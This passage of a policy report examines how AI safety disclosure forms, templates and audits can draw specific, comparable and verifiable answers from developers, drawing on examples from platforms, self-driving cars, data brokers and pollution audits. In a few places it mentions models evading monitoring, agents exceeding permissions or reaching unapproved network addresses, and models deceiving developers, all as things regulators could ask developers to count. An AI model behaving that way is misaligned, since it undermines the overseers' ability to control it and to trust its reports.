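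Concern for reputation alone has not led companies to disclose fully. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. xAI scored at the bottom, and its low marks have not pushed it to disclose more. In July 2026 it was one of three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers safety practices more broadly.

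### Three gaps in disclosure laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to illustrate three mistakes lawmakers make about disclosure.

One reason has been called the *specification gap*, meaning that the law asks for information that can't serve the law's purpose. An author who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular book would need to search the training data for it, but AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. An earlier draft asked for "a description", and legislators weakened it after industry groups objected.

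The answers predictably gave little detail. OpenAI wrote that it used publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which describes most large developers equally well. Google published one brief statement for products ranging from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave more detail and tried to cover every item in the law. xAI sued to block the law.

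The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone can make companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A precise answer, however, could help copyright owners sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, as much as 600,000 maximum penalties. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. In the unravelling model, disclosure therefore has a very large cost and silence has almost none.

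The *impact gap* arises when even a good disclosure changes nothing, because readers can't understand it or have no better product to choose. This gap matters less for a safety questionnaire, because the main reader is a regulator with technical staff and legal powers. The other two gaps apply fully. A question about "robust" security is badly specified, and a developer that describes a weakness precisely may help a future plaintiff.

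SB 53 could repeat these mistakes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises it for requiring companies to disclose only what they intend to do. But California can still ask for more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes as it starts to implement the law.

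### Questions that are harder to answer vaguely

The most useful change is to *ask about the threshold and the last time a model reached it*. "Would you delay a dangerous model?" invites a "may". A regulator could ask instead:

*(a) What test result would make the company delay a release? (b) On what date did it set this limit? (c) What is the highest result of any model tested since then? (d) On what date did a model last reach the limit, and what did the company do in the next 30 days?*

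A company without a limit would have to write "none set". Most of the answers are facts that the regulator could check, so a false one would be a lie rather than an optimistic description. A company could still set its limit so high that no model would reach it. Item (c) helps here, because a limit of 90 looks less impressive next to a best result of 31.

*Reason codes* can separate companies that don't know from those that won't say. In Dye's model, low scorers can hide because "we have no figure" covers both. A form could replace "not measured" with four answers:

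| Reason | What the company must add |
|---|---|
| No suitable test exists | What it looked for, and when |
| A test exists, but the company did not run it | Why not, and any planned date |
| The company ran a test but does not trust the result | The result and the suspected fault |
| The company has a result but will not write it here | How the regulator's staff can see it |

A developer with an embarrassing result would then have to choose from the last two rows or lie. The codes should also make it less risky for a developer to admit that it really doesn't know a figure, since the regulator would no longer have to treat every missing figure as a bad sign.

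For *changes since the last report*, Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it. The easiest format is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu examined one redline and found that it marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history missed two of them. But a redline marks every corrected comma, so a company that rewrites a whole document can hide an important change among minor edits. It would be best to require both the redline and the list, with the old and new wording side by side.

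Regulators can also use software to mark sentences that a company copied from its last report or that closely match other companies' answers. The software can count specific details too, as Hope and colleagues did. For example, "The company maintains strong access controls and reviews them regularly" contains none, while "Sixty people had access on 30 June, and the security team removed four on 2 July" contains two counts and two dates.

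With a dozen developers, though, staff can read every answer and should use the software only to decide which to read first. Repeated text isn't always a fault, because there may have been no changes to report. The simplest test, which needs no software, is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether the answer could still be true.

If the regulator can, it should write back to companies that answer vaguely. The SEC's staff send companies letters about unclear passages in their reports. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) found that companies which had received no letter about their risk factors changed their risk sections more if the SEC had sent one to the leader of their industry, a close rival or many of their peers. An AI regulator could get the same effect by sending every developer an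 anonymised version of each letter. The letter should ask for a specific fact, because a general request for more detail will probably just make the answer longer.

### Protecting honest estimates

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. In the first model, a safe harbour that reduced the loss caused by disclosure from 20 points to 5 would lower the cut-off for silence from 40 to 10.

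Since 1995, American securities law has had a safe harbour that protects a company's forecasts from some lawsuits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that while risk disclosures were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the text more and used more readable language. After the SEC made the disclosures mandatory in 2005, the other companies improved theirs and the gap narrowed. This result is more hopeful than the growth in boilerplate, and suggests that both a safe harbour and a legal duty can improve answers.

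SB 53 has its own limited safe harbour. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, but a company does not have to be specific to qualify for it.

A questionnaire could make that trade explicit. The law could protect an estimate if the company labelled it as one, explained how it arrived at the figure and corrected it within, say, 30 days of learning that it was wrong. The law should not protect statements about past facts, such as whether a test took place. The protection also should not cover the underlying conduct, because developers could then escape responsibility for a weakness by describing it.

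### When precision is the wrong thing to ask for

Developers can reasonably object that some answers are vague because nobody knows enough to be more precise. The framework grades partly support this. The best available answers on securing models, where companies can use ordinary cybersecurity methods, would score 74 per cent. The best on safeguards against misuse would score 40 per cent, and the median score on measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. A company that had to state the exact test score at which a model could escape human control would have to make one up.

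A developer that is unsure what a result means can still say exactly what it did, so vagueness about that is much harder to excuse. It can write, "We ran three tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, it succeeded in 12 of 300 attempts, and we don't know what rate would be dangerous." If the developer could only guess at a number, the form can let it give a range and explain what would narrow it.

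Developers also want to be able to change their methods as they learn. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) cites the flexibility SB 53 leaves developers as one reason for supporting the law. A duty to list changes preserves that flexibility, since a company may still revise any commitment if it discloses the revision. Zhu notes that Anthropic's compliance framework already promises a changelog with justifications.

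The liability problem is harder to solve. If the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise, careful companies that promise the most take the most legal risk. Safe harbours only partly help, because protection for estimates doesn't cover missed commitments. A regulator can ask fewer questions about what companies promise and more about what has already happened. It can also set a few minimum commitments, so that no company gains by promising less than the others.

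Finally, companies can learn to satisfy any measure of specificity. Shen and colleagues give an example from food labelling, where a new rule on sesame led producers to report it in more products because they were less likely to be penalised for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. An AI developer might similarly list thousands of data sources without identifying which ones mattered. It could also write, "Since 12 March 2019, our 14-person team in Oslo has taken access control seriously." That sentence includes a date, a number and a place, but no information about who can copy the weights. A program that counts details would score it highly, so a person who knows the purpose of the question should read every answer before the regulator accepts it.

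## Do standard forms make companies' answers comparable?

Companies that can choose how to answer often answer vaguely, so a regulator might send them all a form with fixed boxes, units and codes. Such a *template* leaves less room for vagueness, but two companies can still put different things in the same box. There is better evidence from other industries on how often this happens, because their regulators have required standard reports for longer.

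### One template for eight platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how they remove posts, suspend users and otherwise moderate content. For each decision, a platform sends a record to a public database, giving the reason and stating whether software found the post or made the decision. It also publishes regular reports with totals for the same activity. Early reports differed so much in format and categories that researchers struggled to compare them. From 1 July 2025, the European Commission therefore required a common template for the reports and adjusted the database to match.

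Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first results. They checked the reports of eight platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube) for the second half of 2025 against the 630 million records that the same platforms had sent to the database in those months. They assessed format, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and found that no platform did adequately on all four.

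Some of the errors were trivial. Several platforms used the wrong code for Greece, and TikTok used country codes for seven languages, such as "ie" for Ireland instead of "ga" for Irish. Other errors left gaps in the data. The template required accuracy figures for automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, X covered seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. Timeliness also varied. LinkedIn sent records to the database every day with almost no delay, while X sent hardly any for the first 56 days and had a median delay of 31 days.

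The number of users should have been one of the easier questions. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Businesses and visitors can count as users too, but adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month gives only 28.5 million, so YouTube's figure was 1.65 times a very generous maximum. (It also left the figure out of the standard file, which contained only a link to a PDF.)

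Google, which owns YouTube, complained in its report that the Commission had not explained exactly how to count users. The complaint is partly fair. Platforms must by law count only once a person who uses both the app and the website, but they are not required to track individuals, which they may need to do to comply. But Google also wrote that the number of users should not generally exceed the number of residents plus businesses, which is 26.5 million for the Netherlands. And it attributed possible double counting to the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although its figures covered signed-in users.

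Mistakenly counting devices instead of people makes little difference for YouTube, because its EU total of 479 million is far above the 45 million at which the strictest duties begin. The same mistake could bring a platform with 30 million real users under those duties.

### Two answers from the same company

Several platforms gave the Commission very different figures for the same activity in the report and in the database, although one would expect a company that misreads a question to misread it the same way each time. The table shows how many times they reported acting on their own initiative against content that broke their rules.

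| | Records in the database (millions) | Total in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, users' posts | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

For actions that followed an outsider's complaint about illegal content, Snapchat's discrepancy was in the opposite direction, with 1,755,538 actions in the database and 2,961 in its report.

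Even when the totals in a company's report and the database were close, its descriptions of the decisions sometimes differed. Pinterest's two totals were within 10 per cent of each other. But it recorded nearly all of its decisions in the database as only partly automated, while its report attributed a very high share to automation alone. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated.

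Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which figure in each pair was right, or why the two differed. Separate teams may have interpreted the rules differently, or one system may have failed to pass on its data. X's report was much more complete than its database records, which suggests that different people were responsible for each.

The templates solved the problem of layout. Researchers who had previously compared the reports with the database by hand could now do much of the work with a program. The contradictions were easier to find because both systems used matching categories. But the templates did not explain clearly enough what "automated" meant or how to count a user, so companies reported different things in the same boxes. These were the first reports under the new rules, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the templates improved the reports.

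"Accuracy" has the same problem. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the template requires an accuracy figure but doesn't specify what platforms should calculate it from. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals after complaints. If it treats every other removal as correct, its accuracy is 95.3 per cent. If experts re-examine a random sample of the removals and find 8 per cent were wrong, its accuracy is 92 per cent. The first method also rewards a platform for rejecting complaints, since granting half as many would raise its score to about 97.7 per cent.

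The template does require platforms to describe their methods, so readers can see when two figures are not comparable, but they usually cannot convert one into the other. YouTube reported that its automated systems had a *recall*, the share of rule-breaking content they catch, of 0.15 per cent for users' posts and 99.96 per cent for advertisements. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated the two figures differently than that its systems catch nearly all rule-breaking advertisements but almost no rule-breaking posts.

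### When companies decide what counts

California's experience with self-driving cars shows that a form can measure the wrong thing precisely. Companies testing these cars on public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual count of "disengagements". The state defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the driver to take over immediately. The DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020) has boxes for each vehicle's monthly miles and yearly disengagements, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile.

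But each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover. In November 2017, a driver took control of a car owned by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise left the event out of its report because it saw no immediate danger and no system failure, according to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*. The same article reports that Nvidia counted disengagements at the start and end of a drive, while Nissan didn't. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* notes that Waymo told California its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Some manufacturers also left out takeovers they considered unnecessary in hindsight, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

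Apple changed which disengagements it counted partway through a report on its self-driving cars. From April 2017 to June 2018, the cars drove 24,604 miles and had 76,557 disengagements, about three per mile. In July 2018, Apple began reporting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives the new figures as 28 disengagements in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, a reported rate about 6,000 times lower than before.

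For the same reporting year, Waymo reported one disengagement every 11,018 miles and Cruise one every 5,205 (Bigelow, 2019, *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California*). Cruise did almost all its testing in San Francisco and said it looked for the hardest situations there. Even if both companies had defined disengagements identically, Cruise's rate would have reflected the difficulty of the roads as well as the quality of the cars. A company could also improve its rate by telling its drivers to intervene later, a dangerous practice for a safety report to encourage.

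The state dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report total miles and three kinds of event, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes:

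- *Hard braking* during tests means that a car in self-driving mode slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- *Immobilisation* means that a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone drives or retrieves it. The company reports how many minutes it was stuck.
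- A *system failure* means a malfunction that keeps the car from driving itself reliably. During tests, the company reports each time a driver took over because of one.

Sensors can identify hard braking without anyone deciding whether it was important. But the definition of a system failure still depends on what a company considers reliable, so some of the old disagreements may return.

The braking figures will be consistent, but they will not rank companies by safety. A car that never notices a child records no hard braking, so it can look safer than one that brakes hard to avoid the child. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data collected for monitoring often cannot support comparisons of this sort. A fair comparison also needs to account for how much each system operated and under what conditions. Federal crash reports have not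 included even the amount of operation. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily but other companies do not, so researchers cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. Equal incident counts at two AI developers would likewise reveal little about their relative safety if one ran a thousand agents and the other ran a million.

### A list of figures without a form

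California took a looser approach to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information about people who are not their customers. State law lists the figures each broker must publish every year, such as how many people asked the broker to delete or stop selling their data. But brokers publish these figures on their own websites, in whatever format they like.

Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers before the 1 July 2025 deadline and again 45 days after it. On the second visit, only 9.2 per cent of brokers published everything required, and 45 per cent published no figures. A broker failed to comply fully if it omitted any of five kinds of request, but even the most widely reported kinds appeared on only 53 per cent of websites.

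The published figures were also hard to compare. Brokers may include requests from outside California if they say so, but 69 per cent did not say where their requests came from. If two brokers each report 10,000 requests, one may be counting only requests from Californians and the other requests from anywhere in the world. For 44 per cent of brokers, the researchers either could not confirm that the figures covered the right year or found that they did not.

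Brokers also submit figures to a central registry, but the agency that runs it stored missing answers as zeros. This undermined the registry as a check, because a broker that had not answered looked like one that had received no requests. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the registry's figures for 2024 with those on the websites of 457 brokers. The figures should have been the same, but they were identical for only 27 brokers (5.9 per cent).

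Enforcement was also weak. A broker that fails to register faces a fine of $200 a day, but the law sets no fine for failing to publish the figures. The study cannot separate the effect of weak enforcement from that of the missing template. Still, the researchers had to read hundreds of privacy policies to collect five numbers, and a standard file would have made the omissions much easier to find.

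### What a template can and cannot fix

The same division runs through all these cases:

| Figure | What the rules fixed | What companies still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Users of a platform | One monthly average for each country | How to avoid counting a person twice |
| Accuracy of automated moderation | A score for each official language | How to find out which decisions were wrong |
| Disengagements | Vehicle, month and miles driven | Which takeovers were necessary for safety |
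| Requests to data brokers | Kinds of request and calendar year | Whether to include people outside California |

A template can standardise fields, units, codes and dates, but companies may still count different things or measure them differently. Definitions on the form can prevent some of these differences. For example, California could tell data brokers to count only Californians.

But a definition is useful only if companies have the records to follow it. Snapchat explained that it generally did not track the language of its users' content, so clearer wording would not have produced accuracy figures by language. The European template had no good way to handle this. Trujillo and colleagues suggest allowing a different breakdown under stated conditions. Snapchat's figures by country would then carry a label so that readers don't mistake them for figures by language.

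### The forms that already exist for AI

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is the closest that AI regulation has come to a conventional template. The Commission published it in July 2025 as part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies that sign the code can use it to record the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The form covers facts such as a model's release date, its size, the sources of its training data, and the computation and energy used to train it. It also marks which answers are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build products on the model.

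Some of its boxes are well designed. Developers must give their energy use in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and explain in a separate box how they measured it. But two developers could still report different figures for identical training runs if one measured only the electricity its chips used and the other measured the whole data centre, including cooling. If cooling and other equipment add 20 per cent, the first would report 10,000 megawatt-hours and the second 12,000. Readers could see the difference in the box for methods, but the figures still wouldn't be comparable, as with the platforms' accuracy figures. The form also has little on dangerous capabilities, because the code deals with those in separate written reports.

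Since March 2022, China has required any company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. The company reports the algorithm's type and purpose and attaches a security self-assessment. The government publishes part of the filing. China later extended the requirement to services that generate text, images and other content.

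A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 specified in much more detail how companies should assess generative AI. It required each company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination and incitement to subversion. The company then had to test its model on at least 1,000 of those questions and get acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time.

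This fixes the sample size and the pass mark, but not the difficulty of the test. Each company could write its own questions and grade its own model's answers. If one company asks openly for forbidden content and another disguises the request, the same model might score 95 per cent on the first test and 80 on the second. STREAM has a similar limit, since a developer can describe its test completely even if no other developer uses the same one.

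The third form is a voluntary questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks among the G7 governments, and has been open since February 2025. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes structured questions about 11 actions in a code of conduct for developers. But many of the questions ask for descriptions. The 2025 form began by asking how each organisation defined and classified AI risks, so companies supplied their own definitions.

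The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* presents early findings from 20 organisations' submissions, across a range of countries and industries. Submissions varied in length. The Japanese AI company ABEJA sent 10 pages, Hitachi 18 and Amazon 23, according to a list in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them, so nobody asks a company to fill a gap or explain an odd answer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the OECD's form an initial attempt to standardise such reports, and note that taking part is voluntary.

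Still, a form can prevent companies from choosing which subjects to discuss. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out unlisted developers, including some of the leading ones. A form with a box for each of the 24 risks would at least make the omissions visible. Saeri and colleagues recommend a standard list for all companies, with additional risks that depend on a company's industry and role in AI.

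### Would a standard form freeze a young science?

Critics worry that a government will standardise a bad measure before anyone has found a good one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that imposing one wrong method on every company is worse than having companies use different methods and disclose them. They work at Meta, which has to file two of the eight platform reports, but their argument is serious. Benchmarks go out of date so quickly that a form that required the best method of 2024 would now collect scores that hardly anyone uses.

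Disengagement reports show that the danger is real. Journalists were already describing the inconsistencies in early 2018, but California did not publish draft replacement rules until August 2024 and took another 20 months to finish them. Replacing the measure also means that nobody can directly compare the old and new reports to work out whether the cars have become safer since 2018. Lin and colleagues note that comparisons across reporting periods have to allow for changes in what companies measure.

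The usual remedy is to number the form's versions and divide it into parts that change at different speeds. The short core that companies answer every quarter would stay the same for perhaps five years, since facts like how many people can copy the weights remain meaningful even if testing methods change. California, for example, kept mileage figures when it changed the rest of its reporting rules. Companies reported test miles on the old form and report total miles under the new rules.

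Newer questions, such as those about attempts to evade monitoring, would go in an experimental part of the form, where each would lapse unless the regulator renewed it, perhaps every year. Companies could add a field for a test that the form didn't anticipate, if they defined it. If several developers added similar fields, the regulator could write a common definition and try it in the next version. Every answer would carry the form's version number, so that later readers wouldn't mistakenly compare figures with different definitions.

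As with benchmarks, the law should leave the details to the regulator, so that it can change the form without new legislation. But the regulator should avoid changing the core questions every year, because that would make answers harder to compare over time.

The objection is much stronger for methods than for counts. Requiring one way to measure whether a model can deceive its developers might well hold back research, but requiring developers to say how many attempts they made would not. Where methods are still unsettled, companies can report a common measure alongside their own, as with test results. For instance, platforms could have a second person re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen removals, and also report accuracy however they preferred.

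### Where standard forms worked

Standard forms have worked best when a record can settle the answer. A record can settle whether a vehicle braked hard under California's definition, but it could not settle what counted as a disengagement under the state's definition of that term. It also helps if every report draws on the same record. Where a platform's two totals nearly matched, as with YouTube's advertisements, a single system may have produced both, though Trujillo and colleagues could not confirm this.

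Companies also need a reason to complete the form. More data brokers published their figures after the legal deadline than before it, but many still published none when there was no fine for omitting them. Someone also has to compare the answers with another source. Without the database, YouTube's report of 29.95 million actions against users' posts would have looked normal. Software can reject a wrong country code when a company submits the form, but finding an error like YouTube's requires a second set of records.

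Climate reporting is often used as a model for AI safety reporting. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies began with voluntary reports in inconsistent formats, researchers documented the gaps, a task force recommended a common framework in 2017, and governments later made such reporting mandatory. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. But AI safety has no natural unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so a regulator should expect to standardise reporting one question at a time, beginning with questions whose answers have an obvious unit.

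If the regulator asks for the number of "serious" incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions, each developer will use a different threshold, as the car companies did. The regulator could instead ask how many times an agent connected to a network address that its operators had not approved, and how many hours the company's agents ran in total. Developers could answer both questions from their logs. But a developer that approved every address on the internet would report zero such connections, so the regulator would also have to ask how many addresses the operators had approved.

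## How can a regulator find out whether an answer is true?

A developer whose logs record 300 unapproved connections can still write "3" on the form. Clear wording only ensures that such an answer is a lie and not a misunderstanding. To deter lying, a regulator needs a way to detect it and a penalty larger than what the company gains by it.

### When a false answer pays

Suppose a false answer lets a developer release a model a month early, and the extra month is worth $20 million. If the developer keeps that money even when the regulator finds out, then in fines alone the lie pays whenever

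gain > chance of detection × fine.

With a fine capped at $1 million, the lie pays even if detection is certain. With a fine of 3 per cent of a $20 billion turnover, or $600 million, it stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds

20 ÷ 600 ≈ 3.3 per cent.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a false statement the law prohibits, a missing document or an unreported incident (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law). Only the state's attorney general can sue. California would have to prove more than 20 separate violations for the fines to cover the gain in this example. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but that would not have covered the gain either.

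The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the European maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It applies when a provider intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or fails to answer. An honest mistake by a company that took reasonable care should escape a fine under either law, since SB 53 excuses reasonable errors made in good faith. (A lower limit of €7.5 million or 1 per cent, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* sets out, covers misleading answers to national authorities.)

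Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the fine in the example were a tenth as large, the chance of detection would have to exceed 33 per cent. But companies also fear lawsuits, bad publicity and their own employees, so the calculation probably exaggerates how tempting a lie is. It still suggests that the AI Office needs a modest but real chance of catching false answers, while California can't deter the most profitable ones with these fines, however well it checks.

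### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on checking answers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to send the state regulator an annual report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that file false reports can lose their licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

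Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. They assigned each of the other plants an auditor at random, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

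Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have preferred figures that would not attract attention, since 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

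The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones, which risked the harshest penalties, cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

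The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in that system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own. The new system didn't reduce the number of missing reports, and in a typical year about 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed none.

AI developers are about to start with the old arrangement, in which companies hire their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because a developer can replace its auditor the next year, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. A regulator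 could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign auditors from an approved list and repeat some of their work. Repeating the work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second person could take a reading from the same pipe with the same instrument.

### Factories and defence contractors that report on themselves

American factories report their own emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors, and found that the readings didn't always show the large reductions that factories reported. A mismatch doesn't prove that a factory lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and neighbouring plants.

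They also looked at first digits. In many collections of measurements that range from very small to very large, the first digit *d* appears with a frequency of

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

so about 30 per cent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. If the monitors' readings for a chemical show it and the factories' figures don't, some factories have probably guessed or invented their numbers. Self-reports can also get better. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to study reports before and after a regulatory change, and reached the conclusion in their title.

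A dozen AI developers will never supply enough numbers for a digit test, and the test couldn't identify who had falsified their numbers. The comparison with monitors is more useful to an AI regulator because it needs only one independent measurement of the same thing.

The closest parallel to questions about weight security is in American defence contracting. Contractors that hold sensitive government information score themselves against 110 security requirements. Scores range from 110, which is perfect, to far below zero. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rates confidence in these scores as "Low" because contractors generate them. Slides from the department's assessors, DIBCAC (2020), describe two more rigorous levels of assessment. At the first, officials review the contractor's documents, and at the second they also watch its staff demonstrate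 the controls.

When these assessors examined about 300 contractors, only about 25 per cent met all 110 requirements, an official told Federal News Network. That figure doesn't measure how many had lied, since a contractor can honestly report a low score. A better test would compare each contractor's self-reported score with the assessors' score.

Contractors themselves have doubts about the accuracy of their scores. MeriTalk (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors whose average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year. Over the same period, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 per cent. Some of the increase in scores may be real improvement, and some may have come from pressure on companies to show progress as compulsory outside assessments approached.

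At least one contractor knew its score was wrong. According to Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, it had a positive score on file with the government while its own assessment had given it −142. It corrected the score three months after prosecutors demanded documents, and later paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* explains that the government had planned to bring in private assessors. The government suspended their assessments in 2026. Contractors must still score themselves, and Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* points out that they remain liable for false scores. Two weaknesses in the plan would also affect AI audits. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the department had not worked out what to do if there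 were too few assessors. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, complained that assessors could reach different conclusions about the same system. If they do, companies with the same certificate may not be equally secure.

### Seven ways to check a developer's answer

| Method | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certification | Whether a named person stands behind the answer | Facts that colleagues kept from the signer |
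| Attached evidence | Counts, dates and documents | Events that nobody recorded |
| Random audit | The same, traced to the company's own systems | Records that someone altered or deleted beforehand |
| Outside testing | Test scores, safeguards, defences against theft | Abilities and weaknesses the testers fail to find |
| Staff interviews | What people actually do | Facts known only to people the regulator didn't meet |
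| Whistleblower channel | Deliberate omissions and ignored warnings | Anything at a company where nobody comes forward |
| Public and supplier data | Computing power, spending, incidents with outside victims | Events that leave no trace outside the company |

**Certification** is useful because somebody has to ask questions before signing, though it doesn't detect anything by itself. The head of security might certify, "I have seen the records behind these figures, and I know of nothing that makes them misleading." The word "misleading" matters because E's general counsel could have truthfully certified that "fewer than 50 employees" had access to the weights, but would have found it harder to certify that the phrase was not misleading. If the law makes the signer personally liable, the company also has to find somebody willing to take that risk, and it would be worth knowing if anyone refused.

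**Attached evidence** would have exposed E's mistake immediately, because the access list included the contractors. But a company can edit a list before sending it. To make this harder, a developer could send the regulator a daily *hash* of its access log, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing any entry in the log changes the code, but the code reveals nothing about the log. If an inspector later asks for the log of 30 June, the company has to produce a file that gives the same code. A match proves that nobody has changed the log since the hash was calculated, but the log could already have been wrong by then.

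In a **random audit**, the regulator chooses a few answers after the company has submitted the form, and traces each one back to its source. Take the quarterly form with 32 answers. If one answer is false and auditors always recognise a false answer when they check it, the chance of catching it is the number of answers checked divided by 32:

| Answers checked | Chance of catching one false answer |
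|---|---|
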